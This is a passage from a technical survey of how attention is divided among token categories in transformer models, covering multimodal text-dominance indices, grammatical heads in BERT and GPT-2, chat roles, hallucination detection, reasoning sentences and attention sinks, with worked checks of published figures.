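| Image | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 9.33 | 92.21 | 24.46 | 14.60 |
| Image | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.91 | 8.07 | 15.63 | 3.36 |
| Image | Kimi-VL-A3B | 2.27 | 3.78 | 28.39 | 2.59 |
| Video | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.72 | 74.13 | 86.95 | 47.84 |
| Video | VideoLLaMA3-7B | 19.14 | 140.10 | 157.53 | 76.26 |
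| Audio | Qwen2-Audio-7B | 1.02 | 3.24 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Time series | ChatTS-14B | 1.52 | 4.37 | 3.52 | 1.37 |
| Graph | GraphGPT-7B | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

In every row, the dominance index is higher in the late layers than in the early ones, which Wu and colleagues describe as text dominance intensifying with depth. But in four of the ten rows, the index is highest in the middle layers.

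The size of the index owes a great deal to token counts. It equals the ratio of the two attention shares multiplied by the inverse ratio of the token counts:

$$\text{MDI} = \frac{S_T}{S_O} \times \frac{n_O}{n_T}$$

In both VideoLLaMA3-7B and the graph model, the category that dominates per token receives the smaller share of attention. In the last two layers of VideoLLaMA3-7B, about 15 text tokens receive 49.1% of the attention and 2,339 video tokens receive 50.9%. Because there are 154 times as many video tokens as text tokens, an even split would already give an index of about 154. The graph model's late index of 0.20 indicates that graph tokens dominate, but the model has about 597 text tokens and 24.5 graph tokens, and text receives 86% of the attention.

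Token counts also complicate a test of whether text dominance is reasonable. Wu and colleagues sorted MMMU-Pro questions into five equal groups by their dominance index in LLaVA-1.5-7B, then removed the images. Accuracy rose from 15% to 20% in the group with the lowest index and fell from 30% to 10% in the group with the highest. They conclude that the model gives images the least attention on the questions that most require them.

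LLaVA-1.5 always has 576 image tokens, so halving the length of the question doubles the index if the split of attention stays the same. The groups may therefore differ in question length as well as in how the model treats the image. The groups may also be small. The accuracies are all multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 questions per group, and a 20-point drop would then mean four more wrong answers.

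### What copying tokens does to the indices

Wu and colleagues attribute text dominance to dilution. In their account, images, video and audio produce many tokens with overlapping content, so attention spreads thinly over them and concentrates on the more compact text. To test this, they repeated the non-text tokens 5 and 10 times while keeping the text fixed. In the late layers, the dominance index of Qwen2-Audio rose from 1.16 to 6.73 with 5 repetitions and 8.70 with 10. The index rose from 3.52 to 9.28 and 16.25 for ChatTS, and from 0.20 to 0.69 and 1.35 for GraphGPT.

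Dilution alone can't raise the index within one head for one attending token. Let $E_T$ be the sum of the exponentials of the scores for text and $E_O$ the sum for other tokens. If the model sees *k* copies of the other tokens and no score changes, the non-text total becomes $kE_O$, and

$$\text{MDI} = \frac{E_T/(E_T + kE_O)}{n_T} \div \frac{kE_O/(E_T + kE_O)}{k\,n_O} = \frac{E_T/n_T}{E_O/n_O}$$

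Adding copies shrinks the attention weights on text tokens and on the original non-text tokens by the same factor, so the ratio between them does not depend on the number of copies.

In the 640-token example, using five copies of the image instead of one would raise the image's attention share from 0.24 to 0.61 and lower the text's share from 0.76 to 0.39. The dominance index would stay at 28.5, but the efficiency index would rise from 7.6 to 17.8. A rise in the efficiency index after copying is therefore not evidence that the model has shifted attention towards text.

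This argument does not show that changed scores explain the whole rise in the published dominance index, because Wu and colleagues average over heads before taking the ratio, and the index can then rise without any change in scores. Suppose the image's share of 0.24 is the mean of two heads, one with an image share of zero and the other with 0.48. Five copies of the image would raise the second head's image share to 0.82 and leave the first at zero. The mean would be 0.41, and the dominance index would rise from 28.5 to 64.5. In the extreme case, in which some heads attend only to text and the others only to the image, the index rises *k*-fold. This is a form of dilution, because each image head spreads a fixed amount of attention over more tokens while the text heads' attention is unchanged, but it depends on differences between heads.

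If the scores do not change, the late audio index can therefore rise from 1.16 to at most 5.80 with five copies and 11.60 with ten. The reported value is 6.73 with five copies, which exceeds the limit, and 8.70 with ten, which does not. The 6.73 is the only one of the 18 values (three models, three groups of layers and two numbers of copies) above its limit. It suggests that copying changed some of the scores, provided that both conditions used comparable inputs and answers. The other 17 values could in principle come from differences between heads, changed scores or both.

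The scores may well change, because copies occupy new positions and, in later layers, each token's vector already reflects the altered attention of earlier layers. Wu and colleagues note that repetition may affect how the model encodes position. Reporting each head's index and its scores before softmax would distinguish between the explanations.

The late dominance index provides little information about which tokens matter. Wu and colleagues removed 90% of the image tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B, either at random or with one of two methods that try to keep useful tokens. The index fell from 15.63 to nearly the same value with random removal (3.49) and with the selective methods (3.51 and 3.46). But accuracy was about three points lower with random removal (30.29%) than with the selective methods (33.35% and 33.70%). Accuracy with the full image was 33.23%.

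### Checking one index against the other

If the dominance index for a single input is above 1, the efficiency index can't exceed it. The dominance index is $R_T/R_O$, the relative attention of text divided by that of the other tokens, and the efficiency index is $R_T$. If text receives more attention than its share of the tokens would explain, the other tokens receive less, so $R_O$ is below 1, and dividing $R_T$ by it gives a larger number. In the example, 7.6 divided by 0.267 is 28.5.

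Most of the published pairs follow this rule. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the dominance and efficiency indices are 2.26 and 1.42 in the early layers, and 33.10 and 14.24 in the late ones. The late efficiency index matches the appendix figures, in which text receives 0.456 of the attention and makes up 118.6 of 3,702.6 tokens.

Three pairs in the main results table break the rule, all from early layers. One is the audio model without copies, with a dominance index of 1.02 and an efficiency index of 1.32. Averaging can explain this pair. Wu and colleagues compute the dominance index from attention per token averaged over inputs, but the efficiency index from average shares and average token counts. Recordings differ in length, so the two methods weight them differently. The dominance index would be 1.61, above 1.32, if it were computed from the average shares and counts. The same difference in method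 may explain ChatTS with ten copies, which has a dominance index of 2.36 and an efficiency index of 2.67.

It doesn't explain Kimi-VL's values of 2.27 and 3.91. The appendix gives 0.011 per text token and 0.0013 per image token in the early layers, which makes the dominance index about 8.5. For the late layers it gives 0.0070 and 0.0025, which makes the index 2.8, not 28.39. A misplaced decimal point seems the likely cause of the 28.39. If the appendix is right, text dominance in Kimi-VL weakens with depth, from 8.5 to 3.9 to 2.8, contrary to the paper's general pattern. The efficiency index also falls, from 3.91 to 2.99 to 2.59, as does text's share of attention, from 0.715 to 0.474.

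### What to report

These checks were possible because Wu and colleagues published token counts and attention shares along with their indices. For each condition, a study should report how many tokens of each category were available to the attending tokens. In the appendix, the average number of audio tokens is 123 for the early layers and 80 for the late ones, so the two groups apparently don't cover the same inputs, and some of the difference between them may not be due to depth.

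A study should also state the order of averaging. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B's late layers, the dominance index is 33.1 when computed from the average attention per token and 25.3 when computed from the average shares and counts. Both methods are valid, but if two papers average differently, readers could mistake the resulting gap for a difference between models.

An average should come with a measure of spread. Wu and colleagues give no error bars for their indices. Li and colleagues report both means and medians. On the Chinese requests, the template's share has a mean of 0.092 and a median of 0.058, so a minority of large values pulls up the mean. Vig and Belinkov measured how far each weight in a GPT-2 head departs from its average over sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1. They used only the first ten tokens of each sentence, to have enough data at every position. The head that attends to the previous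 token scored 0.004. A category share could come with a similar figure or with its quartiles over inputs.

No single measure is enough when token counts differ between models. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) identified image tokens that lie outside the object in question but receive at least 100 times uniform attention within the image. For each model, they report the number of these tokens, their attention relative to uniform, and their share of all attention to the image. Gemma-4-12B has 4.4 per image at 205 times uniform, and Qwen3-VL-2B has 2.7 at 163 times. These multiples are similar, but the tokens receive 63% of the attention to the image in Gemma and 12% in Qwen. Gemma's higher count of these tokens explains part of the gap. The rest probably reflects how many tokens each model uses for a picture, because the same multiple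 of uniform attention is a larger share when there are fewer tokens.

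## What the split shows in language models

Plotting attention shares by head and layer goes back largely to Clark and colleagues, who studied BERT in 2019. Each of their inputs held two consecutive paragraphs from Wikipedia and therefore two separator tokens. For each of the 144 heads, they computed the average share of attention to the classification token, to the separators, and to full stops and commas.

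### Attention to separators in BERT

The favoured category changes with depth. Heads in the early layers often attend to the classification token, heads in the middle layers to the separators, and heads in the late layers to full stops and commas. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention goes to the separators. Most passages were 128 tokens long, so uniform attention would give the two separators 2/128, or 1/64, and their relative attention is therefore above 32. A version of BERT that ignores capital letters showed a similar pattern, so the pattern is probably not an accident of one training run.

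Clark and colleagues doubted that the separator collects information for other heads to read, because it attends almost entirely to itself and the other separator. They suggested instead that attention to the separator is a "no-op", an operation that does nothing. Even when a head's function doesn't apply to a token, that token's attention weights must sum to 1, and placing them on the separator may be harmless.

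To test this idea, they computed the gradient of BERT's training loss with respect to each attention weight. The gradient's size indicates how much a small change in the weight would change BERT's predictions of hidden words. From layer 5, where the separators begin to receive a large share of the attention, the gradients for attention to them become very small, so slightly more or less attention to a separator would make little difference to the output. The gradient doesn't show what would happen if a head could no longer attend to the separators at all.

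### A head for direct objects

The clearest example is head 8-10, the tenth head in layer 8, where direct objects attend to their verbs. In "She read the book", "book" would attend to "read". Words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator token.

Clark and colleagues treated each head as a classifier. For each word, they took the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's prediction and compared it with the grammatical annotation. Head 8-10 found the verb for 86.8% of direct objects. The best rule based on position alone, which always picks the word two places to the left, found it for 40.0%.

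An average over all attending tokens would hide this function. Suppose 5% of tokens are direct objects, which give 0.80 of their attention to their verbs and 0.10 to the separators, while all other tokens give 0.01 to verbs and 0.90 to the separators. On average, the head then gives 0.05 to verbs and 0.86 to the separators, so it appears to do nothing. Averaging separately by category shows that direct objects give 0.80 to verbs and all other tokens give 0.01.

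The accuracy figure doesn't measure the attention share. Clark and colleagues excluded the classification and separator tokens when choosing the most-attended word, so a direct object with 0.6 of its attention on a separator and 0.3 on its verb would count as correct. They report that excluding these tokens made little difference to the accuracy of most heads.

Other heads follow other grammatical relations, with varying success. The table shows the best head for each.

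| Attending word → attended word | Head | Accuracy | Best rule based on position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner → its noun | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object → its verb | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Possessive → its noun | 7-6 | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Preposition → its object | 9-6 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun used as a modifier → main noun | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 7-6 | 34.5% | 26.3% |

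The comparison with position matters most for modifying nouns, where always picking the next word matches the head's 70.4% accuracy. That accuracy is therefore not evidence that the head has learned grammar. No single head covers grammar as a whole. A classifier that learned a weighted sum of all the heads' attention weights found the right word 61% of the time, and 77% when it also used information about the words themselves. Grammatical information is therefore spread over many heads.

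### Parts of speech in GPT-2

Vig and Belinkov asked a similar question about GPT-2 small. Their formula for the share of a head's attention that goes to each part of speech is:

$$P(\text{tag}) = \frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i}\alpha_{ij}(x)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{pos}(x_j)=\text{tag}]}{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i}\alpha_{ij}(x)}$$

Here *x* runs over the 10,000 sentences, and the indicator is 1 if the attended token has the given tag and 0 otherwise. Vig and Belinkov left out all attention to the first token of each sentence, which received 57% of attention on average and over 97% in some heads. They called this "null attention" because tokens seemed to attend to the first token by default when no other token was relevant. If the sums included it, the denominator would equal the number of attending tokens.

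The published figures are therefore shares of the attention that does not go to the first token. Nouns receive 43% in head 0 of layer 9 (GPT-2's layers and heads are numbered from 0), compared with a mean of 21% over all heads. If that head gave the average 57% to the first token, nouns would receive about 18% of its total attention. In a head that gives 97% to the first token, the breakdown by part of speech covers only the other 3%.

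For 13 of the 16 tags, at least one head gives the tag more than double its mean share. These heads tend to cluster by depth. The five heads with the highest shares for determiners are all in the first four layers, and the five for proper nouns are all in the last three. Vig and Belinkov suggest that recognizing names requires the broader context available in deep layers. Comparing heads with each other identifies the ones that specialize, but determining whether GPT-2 as a whole favours nouns also requires knowing how common nouns are.

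They also measured the share of attention *from* each part of speech. Without the first-token exclusion, this would reveal nothing about a head, since every attending token gives out a total of exactly 1. With the exclusion, token *i* contributes $1-\alpha_{i1}$, and the share becomes:

$$F(\text{tag}) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{tag}}(1-\alpha_{i1})}{\sum_{i}(1-\alpha_{i1})}$$

The sums again cover all sentences. Heads in the first layers give little attention to the first token, so every attending token contributes nearly 1. The formula then reduces to the fraction of tokens with the tag, which is the frequency of that part of speech in the text.

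In later layers, the share depends on which tokens give most of their attention to the first token. If punctuation makes up 12% of tokens and gives 0.20 of its attention to the first token, while all other tokens give 0.90, punctuation accounts for 52% of the remaining attention. A high share *from* a category thus identifies the tokens for which the head does something else, such as direct objects in BERT's head 8-10. In GPT-2, the ten heads with the highest shares from punctuation are all in the last six layers. Head 2 of layer 11, for instance, attends from commas to the place name before them, as in "Marietta, Georgia". This probably helps GPT-2 predict the state or country that follows.

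A head that attends by position can also appear to track grammar. Head 11 of layer 4 attends to the previous token in nearly every sentence, and neighbouring tokens in these sentences have a 42% chance of being grammatically related. The head's share of attention between grammatically related words is also 42%, the highest of any head.

### BERT after further training

The early studies used models straight from general training. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), however, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues trained BERT-base further on seven tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. They first sorted whole attention maps by shape. Vertical stripes mean that all tokens attend to the same few tokens, diagonals mean that tokens attend to their neighbours, and some maps combine the two. Block maps show attention within each of two sentences, and all other maps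 count as "heterogeneous".

Kovaleva and colleagues labelled about 400 attention maps by hand and trained an image classifier to label the rest. Between 32% and 61% of maps were heterogeneous, depending on the task. They treat this as an upper limit on the share of heads that could carry linguistic structure beyond adjacency and separators. The limit may be too low, because a head like 8-10 would probably appear as a vertical stripe on the separators, with a few weights elsewhere.

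The researchers then checked whether the stripes fell on nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects or negation words. They fell almost exclusively on the classification and separator tokens. In all seven tasks, earlier layers attended more to the classification token and later layers more to the separators, as in BERT before further training. After that training, some heads attended more to nouns, direct objects or negation words, but this attention was negligible compared with the attention to the special tokens.

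This may not conflict with the 43% noun share in GPT-2, because the two studies measured attention differently. When a sentence contained several nouns, Kovaleva and colleagues used only the one with the most attention, while Vig and Belinkov added up the attention to all of them. Five nouns with 0.06 each would score 0.06 by the first method and 0.30 by the second. The GPT-2 figures also leave out the first token, while the BERT comparison includes the special tokens.

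For six of the seven tasks, the additional training changed attention most in the last two layers. After this training, replacing one head's attention with uniform weights sometimes improved the results, by up to 1.2 percentage points.

### BERT trained on program code

Attention to special tokens may depend on the text as well as the model. Sharma, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT*, trained BERT-base from scratch on Java code, with the same design and training tasks as the English version. They report average attention of 0 to 0.10 on the classification and separator tokens, compared with 0 to 0.6 for English. Identifiers, the names that programmers give to variables, classes and functions, received 30% to 45% of the attention in every layer except the last.

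The results for English and Java are hard to compare directly because Sharma and colleagues divided the attention to each special token by the number of times it occurs, and Clark and colleagues did not. With two separators per input, dividing this way would reduce an English share of 0.6 to 0.3. That is still three times the highest value for Java, so the difference in method is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

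The identifier figures can't be averages per token, because four identifiers at 0.30 each would add up to more than 1. They are probably shares for the whole category, which would mean they can't be compared with the figures for special tokens. Sharma and colleagues note that identifiers and separators such as brackets and semicolons are the most frequent tokens in code, which could explain their high shares.

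They also tested whether identifiers help detect copied or equivalent code. With vectors from the last layer, a classifier scored 10% higher when it used the identifiers' vectors instead of the classification token's vector. This fits the attention result, but a sum over many identifiers may also hold more information than one token's vector. In another test, BERT had to fill in hidden tokens, and attention was a poor predictor of how well it did. BERT scored 0.99 out of 1 for predicting the right type of token when the hidden tokens were modifiers such as "public", although modifiers received very little attention.

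### Chat roles in long conversations

Current language models usually work in conversations, where a natural way to split attention is by role. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) adds up the attention from each generated token to the system prompt. The prompt's share stayed almost constant within each turn but fell significantly from one turn to the next. The model also followed the prompt less closely as the conversation went on. The paper reports that the two declines occurred together, but only hypothesizes that one contributes to the other.

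The prompt's share of attention should decline somewhat as the conversation grows, because its share under uniform attention falls. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) attributes the drift to this dilution and not to any particular pattern of dialogue. But dilution alone would lower the share with every new token, so it doesn't explain why the share levels off within a turn. Relative attention, which stays constant under pure dilution, would help separate dilution from whatever else affects the share.

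In the same 2026 work, giving the instruction extra attention improved adherence. A boost that grew with conversation length did no better than a constant boost of the same average size, so the amount of attention seems to matter more than offsetting the decline step by step.

*Drift No More?* (2025) found that behavioural drift levelled off over many turns and that reminders of the goal reduced it. The paper didn't measure attention, but if the prompt's share of attention keeps falling while drift levels off, that share can't be the only cause of drift.

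Studies of roles also use different measures. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) compares the share of attention each prompt segment receives with a uniform baseline. *Who is In Charge?* (2025), which studies conflicts between roles, also takes value vectors into account and measures how far each group of prompt tokens pushes the model towards its next token. Its shares therefore measure contributions to the output and aren't comparable with attention shares.

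### Supplied context and generated text

Another split is between the text a model receives and the text it has written so far. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, used it to detect contextual hallucinations, which are statements that the supplied text doesn't support. For each head and each generated token, they computed the lookback ratio:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{A_{\text{context}}}{A_{\text{context}} + A_{\text{new}}}$$

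Both terms are attention per token, so the ratio is 0.5 under uniform attention, whatever the length of the context or the answer.

LLaMA-2-7B-Chat summarized 1,000 news articles and answered 2,655 questions from supplied documents, and GPT-4o marked the hallucinated passages. 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers were correct. A simple classifier was then trained to detect hallucinated passages from each head's average lookback ratio over the passage, with one coefficient for each of the model's 1,024 heads. The table gives the classifier's scores when trained on one task and tested on the other, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

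| Heads available to the classifier | Trained on questions, tested on summaries | Trained on summaries, tested on questions |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 | 85.3 | 82.0 |
| 100 with the largest coefficients, of either sign | 82.8 | 81.1 |
| 100 most positive | 75.4 | 74.4 |
| 100 most negative | 74.4 | 73.0 |
| Layers 1–4 | 69.6 | 64.0 |
| Layers 13–16 | 81.2 | 78.2 |
| Layers 29–32 | 66.4 | 71.4 |

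Accurate text goes with more attention to the context in heads with positive coefficients, and with more attention to what the model has already written in heads with negative coefficients. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the heads with negative coefficients keep the answer consistent with itself. The classifier works best with both kinds of head, and averaging the ratio over all heads would partly cancel the two signals.

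The ratio can also change with the length of the answer, even when the shares of attention stay the same. If a context of 500 tokens receives 0.80 of the attention and the answer so far receives 0.20, the lookback ratio is 0.07 after 10 generated tokens and 0.44 after 100. If hallucinations are more common in some parts of an answer than in others, some of the classifier's success may come from position.

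The pattern of useful heads doesn't carry over directly to other models. Chuang and colleagues applied their classifier to the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, but first had to learn a mapping between the two models' heads. Even with the mapping, the classifier scored 73.5 on summaries, compared with 84.0 for one trained on the larger model. *LEMON* compared LLaMA-2-7B with Mistral-7B, whose lookback ratios at matching layers and heads had a correlation of only 0.04. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, which makes the low correlation less surprising.

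Training can change how much attention the context receives. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) measured the attention from answer tokens to supplied documents, excluding the question and answer choices. After training with eight relevant documents per example, Qwen3-1.7B attended more to the documents, mainly in the middle layers. The middle layers also carried the most useful information in the hallucination test, although the two studies used different models and measures.

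### Sentence types in reasoning

Reasoning models write long chains of steps before they answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) split these chains by sentence type. They studied 20 solutions to mathematics problems by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, half of them correct, averaging 144 sentences each. GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight types, including planning, recalling facts, computing, expressing uncertainty and checking earlier steps.

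For each head, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the attention weights between all pairs of tokens in two sentences, so a long sentence didn't score higher because of its length. They then averaged the attention each sentence received from later sentences at least four places away. In most heads, this attention was spread fairly evenly across sentences. In "receiver heads", it concentrated on a few sentences. To find these heads, they used kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the rest.

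The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis attended most to sentences about planning, uncertainty and checking. They attended very little to computation, although it was the most common type, at 33% of sentences. Disabling the 512 highest-kurtosis heads, out of the model's 1,920, reduced accuracy from 64% to 28%. Disabling 512 other heads in the same layers reduced it to 37%. Disabling only 128 heads did not significantly change accuracy in either case.

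Attention did not always match a sentence's importance. Bogdan and colleagues also generated new continuations with and without each sentence to see how the final answer changed. Planning and uncertainty sentences affected the answer more than computation sentences did, and they also received more attention. Checking sentences had less effect, despite receiving high attention. Across sentences, the correlation between attention from receiver heads and the effect on later sentences was only 0.22.

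A sentence's position also affects its score, as Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge. In a chain of 144 sentences of equal length, a head that attends uniformly would give the tenth sentence about 2.3 times the average attention of the 110th, because of the causal mask. A head that prefers nearby text would have the opposite bias, since a late sentence receives attention only from sentences close to it. Comparing sentence types at similar positions would reduce both biases.

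The same three types ranked highest in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but the differences looked smaller. Bogdan and colleagues used 64 heads for this model because 16 gave less pronounced differences, which weakens the result as an independent check. Two other findings appeared only in the Qwen model. Its receiver heads were more common in late layers, and it concentrated attention more strongly than its version without reasoning training. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applies the receiver-head method and the same sentence types to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but to find influential sentences, not to test the original claim.

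### Early findings in newer models

Later work has supported the finding that delimiters receive a lot of attention. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) found that full stops and the markers for user and assistant turns received large shares of attention in a chat model. It suggests that these tokens serve as reference points for dividing up the text, which differs from the no-op explanation.

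The order of the categories by depth has been less consistent across studies. *LayerCake* (2025) sorted input tokens into punctuation, conceptual words and function words, and measured the attention they received from the first answer token. Punctuation received the most attention in layers 0 to 4, then attention shifted towards conceptual words. In BERT, attention to full stops and commas was highest in the late layers. The studies used different attending tokens and inputs as well as different models, so the newer models may not be the cause of the reversal.

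| Early finding | Evidence from newer models |
|---|---|
| Delimiters receive large shares | Repeated for turn markers and full stops |
| Punctuation receives most attention in late layers | Not repeated in *LayerCake*, where it comes early |
| Determiners matter early and proper nouns late | Partly comparable: conceptual words gain attention after the first layers, but *LayerCake* doesn't separate parts of speech |
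| Further training changes the last layers most | Not repeated for attention to documents in Qwen3-1.7B, where the middle layers change most |
| Single heads follow particular grammatical relations | Not tested by the newer studies discussed here |

Some of BERT's grammatical heads couldn't appear in the same form in most current language models, because a causal mask prevents a determiner from attending to the noun that follows it and a preposition from attending to its object. The noun would have to attend back to the determiner instead. A counterpart to head 8-10 is easier to look for, because an English direct object usually comes after its verb and can attend back to it.

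## Tokens that receive attention by default

Any category that contains an attention sink, such as GPT-2's first token or BERT's separators, receives a large share of attention, whatever its other tokens are. Researchers therefore have to decide how to count sinks before comparing categories, and the best choice depends partly on why sinks occur.

### Why a head needs a default

An attention head's weights must sum to 1 even when no token is relevant. If the head scored all 640 tokens of a prompt equally, its output would be the average of their value vectors, and the layer would add this average to the attending token's vector. The head can instead add almost nothing by putting most of its weight on a token with a very short value vector.

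That token doesn't need an extreme score. If the first token has a score of *s* and the other 639 tokens have a score of 0, the first token's weight is:

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + 639}$$

A score of 6.5 gives the token half of the attention, and a score of 8.7 gives it nine tenths. In a prompt ten times as long, a score of only 8.8 would give it half.

Gu and colleagues found that the first token gets high attention scores in LLaMA3-8B because its key vector points in nearly the same direction as other tokens' queries. This alignment more than makes up for the key being shorter than other tokens' keys, which would normally lower its scores. The first token's value vector is also unusually short. Because of the causal mask, the first token's key doesn't depend on the text that follows, so if every input starts with the same token, that key never changes and heads can learn to match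 it.

BERT has no causal mask, so its first token doesn't have this advantage. But its separators appear in every input and carry little content, which probably makes them a convenient default too.

### What causes sinks

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted models to read very long texts while keeping only recent tokens in memory. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept the last 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it kept the first four and the last 1,020. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and a perfect model scores 1. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their content.

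Xiao and colleagues attribute attention sinks to the softmax, which makes a token's attention weights sum to one even when few earlier tokens are relevant to it. Training can most easily direct the surplus attention to the initial tokens, because nearly all later tokens can attend to them.

Gu and colleagues trained small models to test what a sink requires. When they put random tokens in the first two positions of every training sequence, the sink moved mostly to the second position. They then gave each head an extra learned key with a value vector of zero. The sink moved to this key in 73% of heads and disappeared from the first token, with almost no change in the model's loss (its prediction error). When they made the extra value vector much longer, the sink returned to the first token. A sink therefore seems to work best when it receives attention weight without adding to the output.

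Gu and colleagues also replaced the softmax with a sigmoid that computes each weight separately, so the weights no longer had to sum to 1, and sinks almost disappeared. This supports the softmax explanation, but one of Xiao and colleagues' own experiments complicates it. They trained a model with an extra 1 in the softmax denominator, which allows the weights to sum to less than 1, and the model still needed its first tokens. The extra 1 is equivalent to an added token whose score is always 0, whereas the extra key in Gu and colleagues' experiment could learn to match queries. A default token may therefore need a score that heads can raise when they have nothing else to attend to.

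*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) kept the softmax but added a gate that can reduce a head's output to nearly zero. The gate multiplies the output by numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the attending token. In a 15-billion-parameter model, adding the gate reduced average attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and improved the model's predictions. When the gate couldn't go below 0.5, the first token still received 45.1% of the attention. The attention weights sum to 1 with or without the gate, so that constraint can't fully explain why the first token normally receives so much attention.

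| Change to the model | Measure for the first token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned key with a zero value (Gu and colleagues) | Heads with a sink | 18% | 0% |
| Sigmoid weights without normalization (Gu and colleagues) | Heads with a sink | 45% | 2% |
| Gate on each head's output (Qiu and colleagues) | Average attention | 46.7% | 4.8% |
| Gate limited to 0.5 or more (Qiu and colleagues) | Average attention | 46.7% | 45.1% |

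Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks are useful because they limit how much information mixes between tokens. Every layer does some of this mixing, and too much makes the tokens' vectors hard to tell apart. The risk grows with depth and text length, so larger models and those trained on longer texts should have stronger sinks.

Their training runs fit the second prediction. Models trained on sequences of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer sequences had many. The first prediction fits the Llama 3.1 family, where the proportion of heads giving the first token more than 0.8 of their attention rises from 46% in the 8B model to 78% in the 405B model. Gu and colleagues found such a trend in only one of five model families, but they used a threshold of 0.3, which 99% of heads in LLaMA3-8B already exceed, so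 the proportion had almost no room to rise.

Barbero and colleagues also changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best". The change affected other tokens' vectors much more when the researchers removed the token that marks the start of the sequence. This is weaker evidence, because removing the token can damage the model in other ways. In a small model that they trained with a fixed start token, removing that token raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

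According to all the explanations, a head often has little to add, and sinks let it add little. The explanations differ on whether sinks are necessary. Barbero and colleagues argue that models need them to learn from long texts. Yet after Qiu and colleagues extended their models' context to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on a test of long inputs, compared with 31.7 for the ordinary model. Gates may limit mixing without sinks. If so, models need some way to keep heads inactive, but not necessarily a sink.

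In a model without gates, a large sink share suggests that a head is adding little, but a head in a gated model could give 0.40 of its attention to the image and still add almost nothing because its gate is nearly closed. Studies of gated models should therefore report gate values along with attention shares.

### Visual sinks

Sinks can also occur within an image, where patches with little information draw attention away from the rest. Wang, Yang and Zhou (2025), in *MINT*, found that some heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B concentrate on the end of the image sequence, even when that part contains only padding. The image encoder can have a similar bias. In LLaVA-OneVision, *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* found a set of tokens that attracted attention in many different images.

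A large attention weight alone doesn't identify a visual sink, because the patch may show the object in question. Zhang, Martin and colleagues therefore count only patches outside the object. With 576 image tokens, their threshold of 100 times uniform attention is 17% of the image's attention, so one attending token can have at most five sinks in a head. The test is stricter with 256 image tokens, where the threshold is 39% and the maximum is two.

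A patch outside the object can also be useful, since a desk may help a model recognize a laptop. The bias in the *COOCo* study suggests also checking whether the same position receives high attention across unrelated pictures. If it does, a patch there that lies outside the object is more likely to be a sink.

Removing visual sinks may add little attention to the rest of the image. Suppose the image receives 0.24 of a head's attention, half of it on sinks, and the first token of the prompt receives 0.50. If we block the visual sinks before the softmax, every remaining weight is divided by 0.88. The first token goes from 0.50 to 0.57, but the rest of the image only from 0.12 to 0.14. Redistributing the sinks' attention within the image would instead double the weights on the remaining image tokens and leave all other weights unchanged.

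*MINT* keeps the image tokens with the highest average attention in layer 2 and blocks attention to the others in deeper layers. Wang and colleagues report a 4% improvement in reducing hallucinations and say the model perceives 5% more visual details. However, the method also adjusts the model's predictions by comparing them with predictions made without the image, so these gains can't be credited to blocking alone. The selection rule also doesn't target sinks, since it would keep a sink with high attention in layer 2.

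### Four ways to treat a sink

In the 640-token example, suppose that the first token receives 0.50 of the system prompt's 0.60 share of attention. The table shows the results of four treatments. For the third, assume that the average shares over many prompts are 0.52, 0.10, 0.21 and 0.17, in column order. For the fourth, assume that the first token's value vector is a tenth as long as the others.

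| Treatment | First token | Rest of system | Image | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the sink as its own category | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Drop the sink and renormalize | – | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Subtract the average | −0.02 | 0 | +0.03 | −0.01 |
| Weight by value length | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

Keeping the sink as a separate category preserves the most information. The shares still sum to 1, and the system prompt's share no longer includes the sink's attention. However, it is difficult to decide which tokens belong in the sink category. With a memory of 4,096 tokens, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 11.88 when it kept one initial token and 9.59 when it kept four, and keeping eight improved it little further. Xiao and colleagues conclude that such models use several initial tokens as sinks. A category that contains only the first token may therefore leave some sink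 attention in the system prompt's share.

Dropping the sink makes the differences between the remaining categories easier to see. The image's share rises from 24% to 48%, which makes the image the largest category. The ratio between image and instruction stays the same because both shares double.

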